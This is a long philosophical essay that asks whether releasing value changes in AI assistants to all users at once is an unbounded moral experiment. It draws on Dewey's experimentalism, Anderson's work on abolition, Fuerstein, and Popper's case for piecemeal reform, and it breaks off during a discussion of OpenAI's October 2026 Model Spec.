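# Releasing AI models that carry values to billions of people as a moral experiment without bounds

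## AI models that carry values, and why their release is called an experiment

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build assistants on these models, and people ask the assistants about nearly everything, including what they owe their parents and whether a joke is cruel. Answering such questions requires taking a position on what is good, fair, harmful or proper to say. A model is value-laden if its answers express such positions. Every general-purpose assistant is therefore value-laden, since even declining to answer takes a position on what is proper to say.

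Companies often revise the values their AI models carry. A value change is a change to a model's training, instructions or written principles that shifts those values. In a universal release, a company gives the change to all its users at about the same time. Nobody knows all the effects in advance, and some critics call the practice an experiment on the public.

Philosophers have also used the word "experiment" approvingly in ethics. Pragmatists such as John Dewey hold that moral rules are hypotheses, which people test by living by them and then revise. This view, called moral experimentalism, might support trying out new values in a machine, but the trials pragmatists usually have in mind are small, local and reversible, and a universal release may be none of these. How far the view applies to such a release depends partly on what "experiment" means and partly on how a company changes a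 model's values.

### How values get into a model

An everyday question to an assistant might be, "My mother is 81, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. She won't move to a care home. How do I get her to agree?"

A model that puts personal independence first would begin by questioning the aim. It might point out that the mother has a right to take a risk she understands, and suggest grab rails, an alarm pendant and a talk about what she is afraid of. A model that puts safety and family duty first would accept the aim and advise on which relatives to enlist, which home to visit and how to raise the subject again. Both answers could be factually correct about falls, but they differ in whose wishes count for more.

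A company can move a model from one answer to the other in at least four ways. All of them build on an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. After that stage, the model can write from many moral outlooks and is not firmly tied to any.

One way is to train the model on example answers. Staff or contractors answer thousands of questions the way they would like the model to, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those answers more probable. If the example answers about elderly parents regularly start by asking what the parent wants, the model will tend to start the same way on questions about teenagers or hospital patients that no example covered. This tendency to apply examples to new cases makes the method useful but also makes its results hard to predict. On a World Economic Forum podcast,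 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern AI, compared training to educating a young animal or a young child, and added: "We don't really know what we're going to get."

Reward signals work differently. Raters look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r*, so that the gap between two scores matches how often raters prefer one to the other:

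$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 73 raters in 100 prefer the answer that respects the mother's independence, the gap in scores is about 1. The company then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty of weight β for departing from its earlier behavior. In the idealized version of this method, two answers that were equally likely before training end up with odds of $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$ to 1. If β is 0.2, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 148 to 1, so more than 99 users in 100 get the answer that 27 raters in 100 rejected. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, and β varies between training runs, but the example shows how a divided group of raters can produce a nearly uniform assistant. If the company rewrites the raters' guidelines and a majority of the same size then favors safety, the odds reverse.

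Companies also write specifications that describe how the model should behave, including when to defer to the user, which topics need caution, and how to weigh honesty against kindness. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification takes effect mostly through the other methods, as staff write examples that fit it, raters judge by it, and other models grade answers against it. Changing one sentence can therefore change many grades, which in turn changes the next version of the model.

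Standing instructions, or the system prompt, are text that the company places ahead of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Editing them is the quickest way to change the values a model expresses, and the quickest to undo, because it requires no retraining. A new line about respecting older people's choices could change the answer about the mother the next time anyone asked, in any country where the product is on sale.

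### The charge that companies are experimenting on the public

A change's reach is the number of people it affects, which is separate from its size. A single line of standing instructions can be a small change with enormous reach. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* (2026) that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. That billion covers the users of all AI products, so one company's value change reaches only part of it, though that part can still be very large. If a product has 100 million users and one in a thousand asks something like the question about the mother in a year, the company's choice between independence and safety affects 100,000 families.

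Guterres spoke in Geneva at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of UN member states held on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). He described AI as an experiment on "our own societies", conducted "without a plan and without consent". He argued that no medicine reaches a child until someone has proved it safe, whereas AI reached children's learning, friendships and most private questions before anyone asked what it would do to them. He called on companies to subject every system that children can use to child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.

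In a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026, Bengio said that everyone is now a guinea pig in a vast experiment run by about a dozen people, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Guterres did not name the people running it. Bengio added that makers of aircraft, buildings and drugs must show independent evaluators that their products are safe, while AI companies do much of the evaluating themselves. Six weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he did not use the word "experiment" but made the related complaint that a small group in a handful of countries decides about the technology, yet "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

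Guterres discussed jobs, elections and autonomous weapons, and the threats Bengio listed for the Security Council were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Neither was talking mainly about the moral outlook of chatbots. Their statements show how far the charge has spread in politics, but they aren't evidence of how a value change affects people.

They also combine separate complaints about consent, planning and who decides, though a release can address one without addressing the others. A company could get every user's consent to a badly planned release. An elected body could choose a model's values by majority vote, which would meet Bengio's demand about who decides, but many users would still not have agreed.

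### What people mean by "experiment"

In a controlled comparison, an investigator changes one thing for some people and compares them with a comparison group, people who are otherwise alike but don't get the change. Software companies do this with A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results. With the question about the mother, half the users would get the answer that favors independence and half the answer that favors safety. The company might then count how many users in each half come back the next day or, if it asked them, how many parents moved.

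A deliberate trial without controls is also meant to find something out, but everyone gets the change. For example, a school might start lessons an hour later for a year and track attendance. If attendance rises, the cause may be the later start or a mild winter. A company that releases a model with new values to all its users and then reads the complaints is in the same position.

A de facto experiment is a release with unknown effects that nobody designed as an experiment. For example, refiners began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and researchers took decades to establish how the exhaust affected children's brains. Ibo van de Poel's framework for judging new technologies as social experiments starts from roughly this sense of "experiment".

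One product can go through more than one of these kinds of experiment. OpenAI, for example, ran A/B tests on its April 2025 GPT-4o update before releasing it to everyone. Guterres's phrase "without a plan" fits only a de facto experiment, while Bengio's reference to a dozen people who *run* something suggests a deliberate trial.

The difference matters in practice because the established protections for human subjects were developed for deliberate research. Informed consent is a person's free and specific agreement, given with an understanding of what the researchers will do. In an ethics review, a committee examines a study's plan before the study starts and can demand changes or refuse permission. Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance, recalls the origins of such rules in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The Nuremberg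 Code of 1947 followed the Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979 followed outrage at the US Public Health Service's four-decade Tuskegee study of syphilis. Taylor argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people and that no comparable institution checks them for harm.

### Five missing limits

An experiment is *unbounded* to the degree that it lacks five limits: a defined population, a fixed duration, a set of outcomes that someone watches, conditions for stopping, and a comparison group that does not get the change. A drug trial with all five might enroll 400 adults for twelve weeks, track their blood pressure, stop if more than a certain number fall seriously ill, and give half of them a placebo.

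Population is the clearest case. A universal release affects everyone who opens the product, and also people who don't, such as the mother in the example, who may never have used an assistant. Taylor argues more generally in Issues in Science and Technology that nobody can still assume experimentation is a "bounded activity" affecting one visible group. Some of Taylor's own examples do have bounded populations, however objectionable they are on other grounds. Families who accept free housing in exchange for being subjects in a permanent marketing experiment can be counted, and so can the residents of a refugee camp where a company tries out biometric payments. Regulators have tried to draw similar boundaries for AI with "regulatory sandboxes", where people use a new system while officials learn about its benefits and harms. Taylor doubts that this can work for generative AI, because companies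 are already building it into the base layers of software that people can hardly avoid.

A release has no end date. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a summary of a panel discussion, reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari called AI a massive historical experiment whose consequences may stay hidden for decades or centuries. His claim is about AI as a whole, and no one alive can check the part about centuries. A much weaker claim is enough here, which is that the effects of one set of values are still appearing when the next set replaces it. For example, a family that consults a model about a care home may take a year to decide and longer to regret the decision, and companies replace their models faster than that.

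Without a limit on outcomes, the company can measure whatever is easy to measure, such as return visits and thumbs-up ratings, and decide afterwards which figures count. Choosing afterwards can mislead even an honest analyst. Someone who checks twenty unrelated measures, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "effect" where there is none.

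Companies can withdraw a value change whenever they like, but that is different from having a stopping condition, which specifies in advance the result that will trigger withdrawal. Without one, withdrawal tends to wait for a public outcry, and people protest harms they can see and trace to the product. Slight, steady pressure from a model on thousands of families to overrule an elderly parent would probably not cause an outcry.

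The lack of a comparison group makes the other gaps harder to repair. Once all users have the change, analysts can compare them only with people who don't use the product, who differ in age, income and much else, or with the same users a year earlier, when other things were different too. Yet this may be the easiest limit to restore. A company with 100 million users could withhold the change from one percent of them and have a comparison group of a million. Each limit can be set separately, so a release can be bounded in some respects and open-ended in others.

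### Whether the word is only rhetoric

An obvious objection is that calling these releases experiments stretches the word. An experimenter has a question and arranges conditions to answer it. A company releasing a model wants to sell a product, and if nobody is testing anything, the release is not an experiment. Newspapers change their editorial line and parliaments rewrite divorce law without knowing all the effects, yet hardly anyone calls readers or spouses experimental subjects. On this view, critics who say "experiment" are invoking the horror of the Tuskegee syphilis study to describe ordinary business under uncertainty.

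The premise is partly wrong. Taylor, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the convention of keeping software in "continual beta", where it is never finished and its makers observe users in real time. A company that works this way is testing at least whether people come back. Even if a company recorded nothing, its unknown effects on people would still matter. Leaded petrol harmed children before anyone measured the harm. Taylor similarly argues that experiments are no less problematic when their subjects cannot see them. And if only those who collect data had duties toward the public, a company could escape those duties by collecting none.

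This reply seems right about the duties, though it does less to justify the word "experiment". The main question is whether protections are necessary because somebody intends to learn from people, or because people are exposed to effects that nobody yet understands. Research ethics developed around intention, with some reason, because a doctor who wants a result may be tempted to sacrifice a patient to get it. For value changes, exposure looks like the better basis, but it needs a threshold, or the same rules would apply to the newspaper and the parliament. Part of that threshold is how many people a change reaches, and another part is how visible the change is. Anyone can read a newspaper's new line in print and argue with it, while an assistant gives its advice about the mother in private, and no outsider sees that last month's advice was different.

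The objector is right that an experiment in the full sense produces knowledge, and that a release nobody watches produces very little. But this hardly counts in the release's favor. Volunteers in a drug trial run a risk, and later patients benefit from what doctors learn. People in a de facto experiment also run a risk, but unless somebody tracks the effects, the company will know no more the next time it changes a model's values.

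## Moral rules as hypotheses tested in practice

Philosophers who recommend moral experiments expect people to learn from them, and they offer scattered advice on how to do so. Many of them use the phrase "experiments of living", which comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that because people are fallible, society should leave room for such experiments, so that the worth of different ways of life could be "proved practically". A lawyer who quits law to farm learns what that life is like, and the neighbors learn something about it too.

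The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) reads Mill's own life as the model for such an experiment. Mill's father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in quantity. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about, realized that he would not, and fell into a depression. Poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover. Anderson takes the breakdown as evidence against Bentham's theory and the recovery as evidence for a theory that ranks goods such as beauty and dignity above others.

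Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, is struck by how first-personal this kind of experiment is. Mill was both subject and judge, and he could change course without asking anyone. But he had not chosen the first half, which his father started when Mill was a small child.

Most moral rules bind several people at once, so a single life is a poor test of them. Robert Owen, the mill owner in Schliesser's title, used a whole community instead. In 1825 he opened New Harmony in Indiana, where about 800 people tried to live cooperatively, but the community broke up within about two years. Members had come by choice and could leave, and the rest of Indiana carried on as before.

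### Dewey's method, step by step

Dewey (1859–1952) made experiment the general method of ethics. In *The (Very Needed) Experimental Turn in Ethics*, Belén Pueyo Ibanez finds five stages in Dewey's account of inquiry: people don't know how to go on, they identify the problem, someone proposes a solution, they reason about what it would involve, and they test it in practice.

In the case of the 81-year-old mother who has fallen twice, suppose her daughter has visited her every evening for years. This is a habit in Dewey's sense, something the family does without reflection until it stops working. Then the daughter takes a job two hours away. At first everyone is just uneasy. When they try to say what is wrong, they disagree. The son thinks the problem is their mother's safety, and the daughter thinks it is that he never visits. Pueyo Ibanez stresses this stage because the facts people select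 as relevant shape which solutions they consider. Dewey remarked that philosophers should have called data "takens" instead of "givens", since people select them.

Next, someone proposes that brothers and sisters should share the care of a parent equally. Dewey treated such a value judgment as a hypothesis that if people act in a certain way, certain consequences will follow, and people will value them (Anderson, *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The family can first imagine what the plan would require. The son would have to change his shifts, and the mother would have to let him help her wash. But people often regret decisions they thought through carefully, so the real test comes when the family tries the plan.

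They then judge it by all its consequences, including unintended ones. The son and his mother may become close again, or his marriage may suffer. She may be safer but hate losing her evenings alone. Anderson's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three sources of evidence: people's own desires, the claims others make on them, and the approval or disapproval of onlookers. New regrets, complaints and disapprovals count against the hypothesis, though each can be questioned. A complaint can be unreasonable, and a regret may come only from an old habit that is slow to change.

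The family may revise its aim as well as its rule. Dewey held that people don't know what an end is worth until they know what it takes to reach it. Anderson gives the example of a walker heading for a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log across it is narrow and the walker has poor balance, so the lake starts to look less attractive.

The comparison with science is imperfect. A chemist can often isolate one factor in a laboratory, but Pueyo Ibanez points out that social circumstances are part of a moral problem, so nobody can easily hold them constant. The family's trial is therefore deliberate but uncontrolled, which leaves doubt about what caused the results. Some critics add that consequences cannot determine the standard by which people judge them, but even a family that agreed on its standard would still face doubt about causes.

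Dewey also worried about who does the judging. He thought that people in authority easily mistake what they want for what is right, and that even well-meaning ones are likely to be "isolated from the real needs of others". His remedy was democracy. Free speech lets officials find out what their policies do to people, and elections let voters remove officials who don't respond.

### Why argument failed with slaveholders

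Anderson has applied this method to the abolition of slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says that argument did little to persuade slaveholders. They wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, whom employers dismissed in every recession. Many of them believed they were doing right.

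Abstract principles did not settle the matter either. Anderson (2015) argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* that appeals to the Golden Rule largely failed against moral biases rooted in racism and unequal power. A slaveholder who asked himself how he would want to be treated as a slave could sincerely answer that he would want a kind master.

People's conduct was better evidence. Enslaved people kept escaping north, but free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. Northern workers could also say that they preferred their own lives. Anderson counts everyday resistance as evidence too, such as breaking tools or leaving a plantation without a pass. In her view, moral rules are rules that people can will together, so each of these acts was evidence that some of the people under the rule did not accept it. This evidence was available before abolition, and enslaved people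 knew without an experiment that slavery was intolerable.

Philosophers who opposed slavery had biases too. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French abolitionist, wanted women to have equal rights immediately but proposed freeing slaves over decades, partly because he feared for the economy and the owners' fortunes. Anderson sees racial bias in the difference. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes how many antislavery authors tried to refute the claim that Black people were naturally inferior by saying that slavery degraded its victims' minds, and how some then used the same point to oppose immediate abolition.

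### What emancipation tested

Before emancipation, many people predicted that freed slaves would work only enough to survive unless coerced, and that the economy would suffer badly. Michael Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, summarizes Anderson's findings that in the British case economic incentives were enough to get people to work, and industrialization made prosperity depend less on plantation labor. Because the prediction rested largely on the belief that Black people were lazy by nature, its failure also counted against that belief.

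The result was less clear-cut than this summary suggests. Jamaica's sugar output roughly halved in the years after full freedom, as many freed people left the estates to farm their own plots. Planters could cite the figures as proof that the experiment had failed, but a family that now grew its own food and sold the surplus had reason to think it was going well.

*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats this kind of dispute as part of the experiment. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried systems of free labor after slavery, and in each place freed people fought over the terms. By doing so, they changed how others understood freedom and partly corrected racist perceptions. On this account, people who had never been enslaved had the most to learn. Freed people also won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them based on moral argument alone.

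Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks why a new moral belief should count as learning when the people who call it learning are the ones who hold it. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, answers that people can examine how their belief changed. If it changed through discovery or reduced bias, they have some reason to think the change was progress. She compares this with blinding in drug trials, which makes conclusions more reliable without guaranteeing that they are true.

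It is less clear how far the lesson extends beyond slavery. Anderson gives great weight to resistance by the oppressed, but Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, so sympathy and argument must sometimes work on behalf of those who can't object. They also contributed to abolition. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson lists petitions and a sugar boycott among the things that moved lawmakers, and someone had to persuade people to sign the petitions. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that argument seldom moves people who profit from the disputed practice, though it is hard to tell how seldom from one history, however rich.

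### Feelings as part of the evidence

Anderson's account concentrates on whether predictions about consequences come true. Fuerstein thinks this is incomplete because living under a new rule also changes what people feel for one another. These feelings matter as evidence because they are part of how people understand others' concerns.

Under slavery, white people met Black people mostly in degrading circumstances. Those meetings shaped the feelings that white people relied on when they considered whether slavery was just. Fuerstein concludes that discussion alone tends to favor the existing rule. Imagining a different society doesn't fully solve the problem, because the existing one has also shaped people's imagination. He cites psychological research in which friendships between members of different groups tend to reduce prejudice and anxiety, and infers that some moral views will change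 only after people's surroundings do.

Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Opponents predicted dire consequences, but experience counted against those predictions, which is the sort of result Anderson looks for. He adds that as gay couples married and raised children openly, other Americans met them as neighbors, colleagues and fellow parents, and through these relationships came to see gay families more accurately and sympathetically. Changes in law and opinion then reinforced each other, as ballot campaigns reduced opposition and made further laws possible.

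Fuerstein acknowledges that if a rule shapes the feelings by which people judge it, a bad rule could win approval just as a good one can. Stricter segregation, for example, might make segregation look more just. He answers that in a democracy some of the people a bad rule hurts will recognize the injury, say so, and recruit others, so bad changes tend not to last, though he expects this process to take generations in many cases.

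The answer is weaker for changes that people can't see, such as new values in an AI model, than for the change in marriage laws, which everybody knew about. The new values might cause users to approve of them later, and a company that took that approval as evidence for the change would be making the mistake Fuerstein worries about.

### What a moral trial needs

These accounts point to four conditions for testing a moral rule in practice. People need alternatives to compare with the rule, preferably ones that others are living by at the same time. Those affected must be able to report what happens to them and object, the damage must stay limited, and someone must have the power to stop the test. The accounts state some of these conditions and assume others without arguing for them.

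Mill explicitly called for alternatives, since he wanted many experiments rather than a single approved one. Dewey also wanted people to compare the results of different value judgments, though they could try these one after another. Anderson's most telling evidence about slavery depends on alternatives existing at the same time, since people could escape north only because there was free territory there. If slavery had covered the whole continent, the slaveholders' claim would have been much harder to refute. A universal release of an AI model is closer to that situation than to a continent divided between slave and free territory.

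All three later accounts explicitly call for participants who can report and object. Anderson sets the most demanding standard, holding that people are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design the experiment and interpret it. By that standard, a complaints page that opens after the release is too late. Fuerstein asks for political rights, civil liberties and institutions in which all sorts of people take part. In *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, he argues that Dewey's view depends on openly embracing core liberal principles. If so, the method does not test every moral rule at once, because free speech and some kind of equal standing have to be in place before the results mean much.

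Mill recommends experiments only "short of injury to others". Fuerstein wants trials to respect individual rights and says that successful ones typically start small, perhaps in one workplace or classroom. But he accepts that progress often means acting against strong opposition, and that school desegregation involved real coercion. Dewey's test of a solution includes whether its side effects are acceptable, but people can apply that test after the damage is done. His method at most implies a limit on damage set in advance, since people ruined by a trial can't try something else.

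Writers who treat moral rules as hypotheses mostly assume that people can stop an experiment. Dewey told people to hold their value judgments provisionally, which would be pointless if nobody could act on a change of mind. Fuerstein allows that complaints may lead a society to reject an experiment, but he has a slow process in mind, in which a minority first has to organize and win support while the rule stays in force.

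### Was abolition small, local or reversible?

Abolition counts against the view that moral trials must be small. Britain's act of 1833 covered about 800,000 people, and the United States freed about four million in the 1860s. Britons at the time called emancipation a "mighty experiment". Fuerstein concedes that abolition arose in highly undemocratic conditions and so was not fully a democratic experiment.

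Different places ended slavery at different times and in different ways. In most of Britain's Caribbean colonies, freed people first had to serve an "apprenticeship", working unpaid for their former owners for up to 45 hours a week. Antigua went straight to full freedom in 1834. For four years observers could compare the two arrangements, and American abolitionists toured the islands in 1837 to do so. Parliament had meant field workers to serve until 1840, but apprenticeship ended in 1838 after protests by apprentices and a campaign in Britain. People had tried a rule, objected to it and got it changed, much as Dewey recommended.

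Abolition was also reversible, at least in law. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. People in Guadeloupe remained enslaved until 1848, while in Saint-Domingue the attempt to restore French control led to war and Haiti's independence. Few people now would call reversibility a merit of the 1794 decree. The power to stop a trial protects people only if those harmed by the trial can use it, and in 1802 Napoleon held that power.

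A critic could object that freedom was a right and that calling emancipation an experiment implies that a bad enough sugar harvest would have justified restoring slavery. Experimentalists can reply that emancipation tested the predictions people had used to defend slavery. Fuerstein himself says that slavery's economic inferiority would not establish its moral inferiority, and that people came to value free labor for its own sake. This is a good reply, but giving it means accepting that part of the case against slavery did not depend on the trial's results.

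Keeping abolition small also caused harm. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 kept already enslaved people in slavery and let masters keep children born afterwards in service until the age of 28. Most of Latin America also abolished slavery gradually, partly, as Anderson notes in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, to gain the owners' cooperation. In a gradual abolition, the comparison group is the people still enslaved. When an existing practice does grave harm, a cautious trial prolongs it, and a company whose current model gives dangerous advice could fairly make the same argument against releasing a replacement slowly.

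So a moral change can be very large and still teach people something. In this case free and slave societies existed side by side, and emancipation gave freed people much of their power to bargain, protest and move away. Changing an AI model's values, by contrast, usually gives its users no new power to object.

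## Piecemeal and holistic social change

Emancipation was a vast reform, and people still learned from it. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave reasons to expect that people rarely learn from reforms that large. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism* against totalitarianism while teaching in New Zealand around the time of the Second World War, and called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Both books contrast two ways of reforming a society. Piecemeal change consists of limited reforms, made one at a time so that people can see and correct mistakes. Holistic change, which Popper also called utopian engineering, remakes a whole society according to a plan. Like Dewey, Popper thought of reforms as experiments, but he wrote much more about how big an experiment should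 be.

### Popper's argument

Popper argues that knowledge of society comes from experience. Nobody has much experience of redesigning whole societies, so the knowledge a total plan would require is "simply non-existent". In his view, people can plan single institutions, such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts, because a mistake there would not make the rest of society collapse.

In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) notices a gap in this step. Popper writes that we *cannot* have the knowledge, but his reason shows only that we don't have it yet, and someone might get it by trying. Alexander thinks Popper was right anyway, because Soviet planners tried and failed. If a district's plan called for 1,000 coffins, workers had to make all of them even if only 800 people died. Chandeliers grew dangerously heavy because officials measured a factory's success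 by the raw materials it used.

Every reform also has unintended effects, partly because the people in institutions adapt. If a city caps rents to help tenants, landlords may sell their flats instead of letting them. Popper held that larger changes have larger unexpected effects. The holistic planner then has to improvise one repair after another, which Popper called "unplanned planning", or try to change people to fit the plan.

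When many changes happen at once, it is also hard to tell which one caused what. Suppose a government raises the school-leaving age, doubles teachers' pay and abolishes exams in the same year, and youth crime then falls. Three changes can be made or not made in 2³ = 8 combinations, and the government has seen only two of them, all and none. With ten changes there are 1,024 combinations, and it has still seen only two. A government that makes one change at a time can measure youth crime after each, although other events, such as a recession, can also affect the result.

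Popper's last premise is that planners who rebuild a society need enough power to overrule complaints. The work disrupts many people's lives for a long time, and their complaints could delay it, so planners also have a reason to silence critics. Once they do, they stop hearing what is going wrong. The work would also outlast its first leaders, and their successors might prefer a different plan. Alexander illustrates the timescale with London's Elizabeth Line, a single railway of 42 kilometers. Planners first suggested it in 1919, and it opened in 2022.

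Popper concluded that reformers should look for the most urgent evils and tackle them one institution at a time. He added that this makes agreement easier, because people who could never agree on an ideal society can agree that hunger is bad.

The premises about ignorance and surprise apply to every reform to some degree, so they support caution in general but don't show where the limit lies. The point about hidden causes is the most precise, and it holds however kind or democratic the reformers are. The point about power is strongest against governments that can imprison their critics.

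### Lindblom's case for small steps

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion from watching how officials work. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that no official can rank all of society's values, list every possible policy and calculate the best one. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They only have to decide whether a little more liberty is worth a little less safety in the case before them, not how the two compare in general. Lindblom thought the sign of a good policy was that people with different aims could agree on it. He relied on many organized groups to notice when a policy hurt their interests and push back, so that the next small step could correct the last.

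Much of Lindblom's method suits a model that carries values. The method doesn't require an agreed ranking of independence and family duty, and a company doesn't have one. But it relies on groups pushing back, which they can do only if they see each step, and a company's staff can edit a model's instructions without those groups knowing.

### Problems that don't come apart

Some reforms work only if people make them all at once. At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right. It could not have tried this first with a tenth of its drivers.

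Alexander makes this objection more generally. In his view, Popper offers a false choice between fixing problems one at a time and rebuilding everything, because a reformer could also address a set of intertwined problems together. He calls this multifaceted social engineering, and his examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945.

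Alexander uses an image from evolutionary biology to explain the limits of small steps. Each possible combination of policies is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there shows how well a society with those policies does. A reformer who only ever steps uphill will get stuck at the top of the nearest hill, because every small step from there leads down. There may be a much higher mountain across the valley, but reaching it means changing several policies together and accepting that things may get worse for a while.

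Making things worse for a time to reach something better makes sense only for a reformer with good grounds to believe the better outcome is achievable, and Popper's premise about ignorance is that reformers usually lack such grounds. Attlee's ministers had some. Britain had had national health insurance for part of its workforce since 1911, and the state had coordinated the country's hospitals during the war, so the National Health Service was a smaller change than it appeared. It is also a counterexample to the fear that big plans need dictators, since voters removed Attlee without bloodshed in 1951 and the next government kept the service.

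Popper's defenders also reply that he never set a maximum size for piecemeal reform. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, quotes him in *The Poverty of Historicism* saying that "we have put no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach". Popper says there that the piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, while the holist has decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. By that standard the New Deal was largely piecemeal, because Roosevelt campaigned in 1932 for "bold, persistent experimentation" and promised to drop what failed.

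This answers Alexander's objection to Popper. But if piecemeal reform is a matter of attitude, people can no longer use the term to decide how much to change at once, and outsiders can easily misjudge an attitude. Popper did so himself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote the two books. A modest government that makes ten changes in a year will also have as much trouble telling which one worked as an arrogant government would.

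### Injustice and delay

Small steps can also entrench an injustice. They start from the existing arrangement, and under Lindblom's test they need the agreement of people who already have a say, who often benefit from that arrangement. In 1955 the US Supreme Court told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed". Nearly a decade later, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. Officials could point to each small step as progress, which reduced the pressure for more.

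Popper has a fair answer, since he told reformers to attack the *greatest* evils, and segregation was surely one. His argument doesn't require reform to be slow. Lindblom similarly argued in 1979 that a quick series of small changes can transform a society sooner than a big reform that comes once in a generation. Lindblom's test of agreement is harder to defend. It works tolerably when everyone affected takes part in the decision, but Black parents in Mississippi were excluded.

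The philosopher Gurol Irzik objects to the pace of piecemeal change. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, reports that Irzik finds two rules in Popper, to change as few things as possible and to change each by a small amount. Irzik rejects both because a country with many urgent problems would wait far too long. Afisi agrees about the urgency but thinks reformers can still use Popper's method. They can change many things at once and still learn from their mistakes if they use regression analysis, a statistical method that estimates what each change contributed.

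Regression can separate the effects of several changes only if the changes come in different combinations. If some towns get new clinics, some get new schools and some get both, an analyst can estimate each effect, but no statistical method can tell the effects apart if every town gets both on the same day. A universal release of an AI model creates the same problem, because every user gets the same bundle of changes.

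### Size and reach

Neither of Irzik's rules limits how many people a change can affect, and Popper didn't set a limit either. He counted new taxes and new kinds of insurance as small experiments, though a tax can apply to a whole nation. He could leave out reach because other things limited it. A tax stops at the border, so neighboring countries provide a rough comparison. It usually needs a public vote, and officials take months to bring it in. Changing the daily life of a billion people would have required an enormous apparatus, so a change with enormous reach was nearly always large in other ways too.

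With AI models, size and reach come apart. The size of a value change is how much it alters what a model tells people.

| | Reaches few people | Reaches very many people |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | A school adds one sentence to the instructions of a homework assistant that 300 pupils use | A company adds one sentence to the instructions of a model that a billion people use |
| Large change | Robert Owen's New Harmony, with its 800 or so members | Soviet collectivization of farming; OpenAI's reorganization of its Model Spec in October 2026, if its text is the measure |

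Popper recommended piecemeal change (top left) and warned against holistic change (bottom right). He had little reason to think about the kind of change at the top right, which a company can now make in an afternoon.

Suppose the company's sentence is "When a user asks about the care of an older relative, first ask what the relative wants." Changing only this sentence is good Popperian practice for learning about cause and effect, but the change can still do unexpected harm. Say it leads to serious harm for one user in 10,000, perhaps because a confused parent insists on staying in a house with a faulty gas stove. Among a billion users, that is 100,000 people. Among the 300 pupils at the school, the same rate would have about a 97 percent chance of producing no cases. A trial would need roughly 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of including even one. A very small trial will therefore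 probably miss rare harms that are almost certain to occur when the model reaches a billion people.

Popper worried that a dictator who silences critics loses the information they would have given him. The company loses the same information without silencing anyone, because hardly anyone knows that the sentence exists.

The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes. "Put the user's family obligations ahead of the user's own wishes" is one sentence, but it would alter answers about marriage, work, money and religion. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes a real change of intermediate size. An earlier update reinforced the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model causes no significant harm. This one principle applies to every sensitive subject in every country where people use the product. OpenAI also began gathering difficult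 prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec. Such tests can show whether a change took hold in the model, but they don't measure how it affected the people who got the answers.

### OpenAI's reorganization of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The company calls faithfulness to what people intend the foundation, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and taking care. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had introduced the document with three goals: to release models step by step, prevent serious harm, and protect the company's legal position and reputation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models face situations their instructions don't cover, where they need to understand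 people's values to judge well.

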